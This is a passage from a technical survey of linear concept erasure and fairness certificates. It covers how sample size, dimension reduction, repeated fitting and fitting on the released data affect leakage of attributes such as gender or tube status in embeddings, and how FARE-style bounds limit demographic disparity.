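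Switching to another linear eraser that deletes the same direction does not help, because an unpenalised linear probe does equally well after either one. *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* (2025) also proves this. He et al. tested one such eraser, SPLINCE, on the chest radiographs. It also preserves the vectors' covariance with the permitted task. Retrained linear models scored within 0.009 AUROC of those retrained after LEACE. Shrinking the covariance estimate does not help either, for the same reason.

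### More labels, and more of the rarer class

Doubling n halves the squared residual but moves the reference AUROC only about 29 percent closer to 0.5. The table lists the n at which the formula gives a reference AUROC of 0.52. The first two columns of sample counts assume an attacker with unlimited data. The last column assumes an attacker who has to estimate the residual direction from 10,000 balanced labels.

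| Dimensions d | Balanced classes | 5 percent positives | Balanced, attacker has 10,000 labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 79,000 | 414,000 | 23,000 |
| 768 | 610,000 | 3.2 million | 73,000 |
| 4,096 | 3.3 million | 17 million | 176,000 |

Few labelled datasets are this large. The biographies' training set has less than half the samples needed at 768 dimensions. The chest radiographs, where tubes are rare, would need 2.2 million images, but the hospital's dataset has 19,237.

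When the concept is rare, the number of positives limits how much leakage can be reduced. With 768 dimensions, the reference stays above 0.52 until the fitting set contains about 152,000 positives, however many negatives there are. He et al. required at least 50 images with a tube and 50 without in each diagnosis group before fitting. That minimum makes the fit possible but does little to reduce leakage on new patients. With 50 positives and plenty of negatives, about four fifths of the squared signal would survive erasure for classes two standard deviations apart.

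The fitting set does not need to have the same class shares as the population. If the classes have the same covariance, the shares change only the constant term of LEACE, so a researcher can collect extra positives, provided they come from the same source as the rest. Discarding negatives to balance the classes increases the error. In the earlier example with 500 positives and 9,500 negatives, cutting the negatives to 500 raises the squared residual from 1.61 to 3.07.

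Cheap labels can be worth using even if some are wrong. Suppose that the classes are balanced and a tenth of the labels in each are wrong at random. The group labelled "women" is then 90 percent women, and the fitted difference shrinks on average to 0.8 times the true one, while the noise stays the same. The noise is therefore 1.25 times as large relative to the signal, so the squared residual grows by a factor of 1.56, and 100,000 such labels are as useful as 64,000 correct ones. This holds only for random errors. An automatic labeller that labels male nurses as women tilts the fitted direction towards profession, and adding more labels of the same kind does not correct the tilt.

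The Gaussian simulation of He and colleagues supports the basic claim. But nobody has shown that more data from the same source would reduce leakage in the biographies or the speech frames, which leaked far more than the formula predicts. The refitting test described earlier is a cheap way to check this before paying for more labels.

### Fewer dimensions before fitting

A researcher can lower d, the dimension of the vectors that the eraser edits, before fitting the eraser. Principal component analysis can reduce the vectors to q directions. It needs no concept labels, so the researcher can estimate those directions accurately from a large unlabelled collection. An eraser fitted on the shortened vectors leaves a squared residual of about (q − 1)/(np(1 − p)). With 10,000 balanced samples, reducing the dimension from 768 to 100 lowers the squared residual from 0.31 to 0.04 and the reference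 AUROC from 0.65 to 0.56.

Low-variance directions contribute as much to the residual as any others, because an unpenalised probe can give them large weights. The 668 discarded directions might hold only a few percent of the vectors' variance, but they account for 87 percent of the squared residual.

The gain disappears if the researcher releases the discarded part. Suppose the classes start two standard deviations apart, so their squared difference is 4, and a tenth of that lies in the discarded directions. If the researcher erases gender only within the 100 kept directions and then adds the rest back to restore the original format, a squared difference of 0.4 remains, which is more than the 0.31 that plain LEACE would have left. Erasing the discarded part separately gives no gain either, because the difference left there brings the total back to about 0.31.

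This makes dimension reduction more useful for published vectors than for edits inside a running network, where the next layer needs all d numbers as input. Discarding directions also removes any other information they carry. Removing 200 speaker directions from HuBERT's vectors did little damage to phone recognition, but the same may not hold for other models or tasks.

The fair principal component analysis of Lee and colleagues combines dimension reduction with erasure, and its definition of success has a separate tolerance for each goal. The kept directions must overlap very little with the true group differences, and they must retain nearly as much variance as the best choice with no overlap. A method can easily meet only one of these conditions. Ordinary principal component analysis, for example, retains plenty of variance but may keep the group difference intact.

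### A second round on fresh data

If a probe still finds a signal after erasure, fitting a second eraser helps only if it uses new samples. Running LEACE again on the same samples changes nothing, because their class means are already equal. A second round on n new samples reduces the residual signal by about as much as adding those samples to the original fitting set.

The following calculation from the definitions shows why. Let the two samples give the mean differences δ̂₁ = δ + ξ₁ and δ̂₂ = δ + ξ₂, with independent noise of variance t per coordinate, in coordinates where the within-class covariance is the identity. The first eraser deletes δ̂₁. The second sees vectors that have already lost this direction, and deletes what remains of δ̂₂. Together they delete the plane that contains both, and that plane also contains the average

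$$\frac{\hat\delta_1+\hat\delta_2}{2} = \delta + \frac{\xi_1+\xi_2}{2}.$$

This average is the mean difference of all 2n samples, if both sets have the same class shares. The two rounds therefore delete the direction that one fit on 2n samples would delete, and one more. The extra direction is ξ₁ − ξ₂, which is pure noise and contains almost none of the residual:

$$\text{one round on } 2n:\ \frac{(d-1)\,t}{2}, \qquad \text{two rounds on } n:\ \frac{(d-2)\,t}{2}.$$

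With 768 dimensions and 10,000 balanced samples per round, a second round lowers the squared residual from 0.31 to 0.15 and the reference AUROC from 0.65 to 0.61, the same values as a single fit on 20,000 samples. Each extra round removes one more of the 768 directions for two classes, and 27 more for 28 professions. Splitting an existing fitting set into rounds gains practically nothing, so the method is useful mainly when the samples cannot be pooled, for instance when only the erased vectors remain.

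Fitting one round on each sample has an advantage over pooling them when the samples come from different sources. Suppose gender shifts the mean by (1, 0, 0) in one collection of biographies and by (1, 0.5, 0) in another. An eraser fitted on equal parts of both deletes the direction (1, 0.25, 0) and leaves a gap of about 0.24 between the gender means in each collection, however large the collections are. Fitting one round on each collection deletes both directions and leaves no gap. For this reason, a second round on biographies that the fine-tuned BERT model had not trained on would be worth trying.

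Samples used for a second round become part of the eraser's fitting data, so a later audit needs another labelled set.

### Fitting the eraser on the data to be released

A hospital that publishes one fixed collection of vectors can fit the eraser on that whole collection, where the guarantee is exact, because the eraser doesn't need to work on future patients.

He and colleagues tried this on the chest radiographs, in an analysis they added after their main experiment. They compared LEACE with their variant that equalises the means separately within each diagnosis. The attacker was a logistic regression trained with the diagnosis and tube status of some other patients, whose vectors went through the same eraser but were not used to fit it. The table gives the attacker's AUROC for patients without a collapsed lung, then for patients with one.

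| Eraser | Fitted on | RAD-DINO | DINOv2 | BiomedCLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LEACE | Other patients | 0.608 / 0.604 | 0.619 / 0.596 | 0.600 / 0.576 |
| LEACE | The release | 0.564 / 0.530 | 0.576 / 0.551 | 0.560 / 0.526 |
| Within-diagnosis variant | Other patients | 0.651 / 0.594 | 0.666 / 0.585 | 0.635 / 0.575 |
| Within-diagnosis variant | The release | 0.502 / 0.483 | 0.539 / 0.507 | 0.497 / 0.496 |

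Fitting the within-diagnosis variant on the release brought the linear attacker to chance in nearly every case. The exception was DINOv2 at 0.539, which is within two standard errors of 0.5 and is based on only 170 images with a tube. Fitting LEACE on the release also reduced leakage, but the attacker stayed above chance because LEACE equalises the means over all patients together and leaves a difference within each diagnosis.

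Even after training on a million radiographs from other hospitals, a linear attacker would find no difference in average score over the release, because the guarantee holds for any linear weights. The guarantee does not cover neural networks. After the best of these fits, a neural network still reached 0.655 for RAD-DINO, 0.660 for DINOv2 and 0.662 for BiomedCLIP.

The protection does not extend to later patients. If the hospital uses the same map on next year's radiographs, the residual formula applies to them as it does to any new data. Refitting the eraser for each batch solves this as long as no vector appears in two releases. Two erasers fitted on different batches delete slightly different directions, so an attacker who holds both edited versions of a vector can recover the original, up to rounding.

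The release can also leak through its subsets. In a random half, the class means differ a little by chance, and an outside attacker can't predict the direction. Among patients over 70, or those from one scanner, the means may differ in a consistent direction that an attacker could learn from other data. The within-diagnosis variant prevents this leak for the two diagnosis groups because the researchers named them in advance, but it needs enough labels in each.

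The most awkward case is an attacker who knows the concept for some of the people the eraser was fitted on. As calculated earlier, a probe trained on part of the fitting set ranks the rest in reverse. Johansson (2024) proved an extreme case of this in *What Happens to a Dataset Transformed by a Projection-based Concept Removal Method?* If each vector in the erased dataset is classified by the nearer of the two class means computed from the other vectors, the classification is always wrong. The two class means are equal in the full erased dataset, and leaving a vector out moves its own class's mean away from it, so the other mean is now closer. Johansson proved this for Mean Projection, but the argument uses only the equality of the means, so it also covers LEACE.

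The experiments used INLP on product reviews labelled by sentiment. Cross-validated accuracy fell far below chance within a few rounds, and almost immediately to zero when the vectors were word counts. Johansson also recovered the labels without knowing any of them, by splitting the vectors into two groups so that the vectors within each group were as dissimilar as possible. With many more dimensions than samples, this often reproduced the original classes perfectly. It could do so even when the labels were initially unrelated to the vectors, because erasure had encoded the labels in the data.

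With more samples than dimensions, the trace is fainter, but an attacker can still use it. Suppose a hospital releases 10,000 balanced vectors with 768 dimensions, and an attacker knows 2,000 of the labels. If the hospital fits the eraser on the whole release, the formula for reversed probes gives about 0.42, or 0.58 once the attacker flips the ranking. If it fits the eraser on 10,000 other patients, the attacker reaches about 0.56, so fitting on the release gives no added protection against this attacker.

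A hospital can avoid the reversal by leaving the attacker's patients out of the fit, as He and colleagues did. This works only if the hospital knows whose records the attacker holds, as it might when the suspect is another clinic in the same study. Johansson recommends setting aside data for fitting when there is enough. This avoids the reversal but brings back the ordinary residual.

### Bounds that hold for new data

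These remedies all lower the expected leakage but don't limit how large it could be. Research on fair representations has developed certificates that do this. When a data owner publishes vectors and other people train classifiers on them, a certificate gives an upper bound on how unequally any of those classifiers can treat two groups. The usual measure is the demographic parity distance, which is the difference between the two groups' rates of positive decisions.

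Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues (2022), in *FARE*, start from a known inequality. If h* is the best possible predictor of group membership from the vectors, and BA(h*) is the average of its accuracies on the two groups, then every classifier g satisfies

$$\Delta(g) \le 2\,\mathrm{BA}(h^*) - 1.$$

Nobody can compute h* for ordinary vectors, because practically every vector is unique and the data don't show how many women and men share it. FARE avoids this problem by using a decision tree to sort the inputs into k cells and giving every input in a cell the same vector, so the encoder outputs only k different vectors. The best predictor then guesses the group that is over-represented in each cell, and its accuracy depends on a short list of proportions.

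Held-out data can be used to bound these proportions. The procedure computes exact confidence intervals for each group's overall share, then for its share within every cell. It then bounds the weighted average over the cells with Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an average of bounded quantities is likely to stray from its expected value. The three error probabilities add up to 5 percent, and the result holds for any distribution of the data and any downstream classifier.

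Suppose a tree has two equally common cells, one 60 percent women and the other 40 percent, and the overall shares of women and men are known to be equal. The inequality gives a limit of 0.20. With 1,000 held-out biographies in each cell, the upper confidence limit on the larger share in each cell is about 0.635, which raises the certificate to about 0.27. The certificate becomes tighter with more held-out data and looser with more cells.

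On a health dataset with age as the protected attribute, one FARE encoder had a measured distance of 26.2 percent and a certificate of 39.1 percent. Jovanović and colleagues trained 24 more classifiers on its output, half of them to be as unfair as possible, and the distance stayed below the certificate for all of them. When they reused such encoders for other prediction tasks, some certificates were as loose as 73 percent.

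*Fair Representation Learning with Controllable High Confidence Guarantees via Adversarial Inference* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that lets the user choose the limit on disparity and the confidence level. It trains an encoder and an adversary on one part of the data, then computes a confidence interval for the adversary's disparity on another part. If the upper end exceeds the limit, the method returns no encoder. The guarantee assumes an optimal adversary, which gradient training only approximates. This assumption is a serious weakness, because trained probes often missed signal in the previous section.

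Neither certificate transfers directly to LEACE. Its output is continuous, so FARE's cells would contain one vector each and the limit would be close to 1. Replacing each erased vector with the nearest of k fixed points would make the procedure usable, but would lose most of the detail in the vectors. Jovanović and colleagues tested encoders built by clustering and expect a poor trade-off from any that ignore fairness. Any valid limit covering all classifiers would still be large after LEACE, because a neural network reached an AUROC of at least 0.863 on the erased face photographs. That corresponds to a distance of about 0.56 if the scores are normally distributed.

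A bound for linear probes alone is a more reasonable goal, and the sample-size theorem of Lee and colleagues comes closest to one. It gives a sample size at which the overlap between the kept directions and the true group differences stays below ε with a stated probability. A short calculation shows that the remaining mean difference is then at most ε times the original. This does not cap a probe's AUROC, because the bound applies to raw distances and a probe can amplify a small difference along a direction with little variance.

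For a fixed eraser, the Vapnik-Chervonenkis inequality from classical learning theory bounds the gap between measured and true rates for all linear threshold classifiers at once, but the bound is too loose to be practical. With 768 dimensions and a million held-out samples per class, a textbook version puts the upper limit on the true disparity about 0.47 above the largest disparity found in the sample.

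The unbiased estimate of the residual gives a tighter limit under stronger assumptions. In the earlier example with 2,500 held-out samples, the estimate was 0.31 with a standard deviation of 0.10, which gives a one-sided 95 percent upper limit of about 0.47. If the classes are Gaussian with a common covariance, any linear probe on new data from the same source should then have an AUROC of at most about 0.69.
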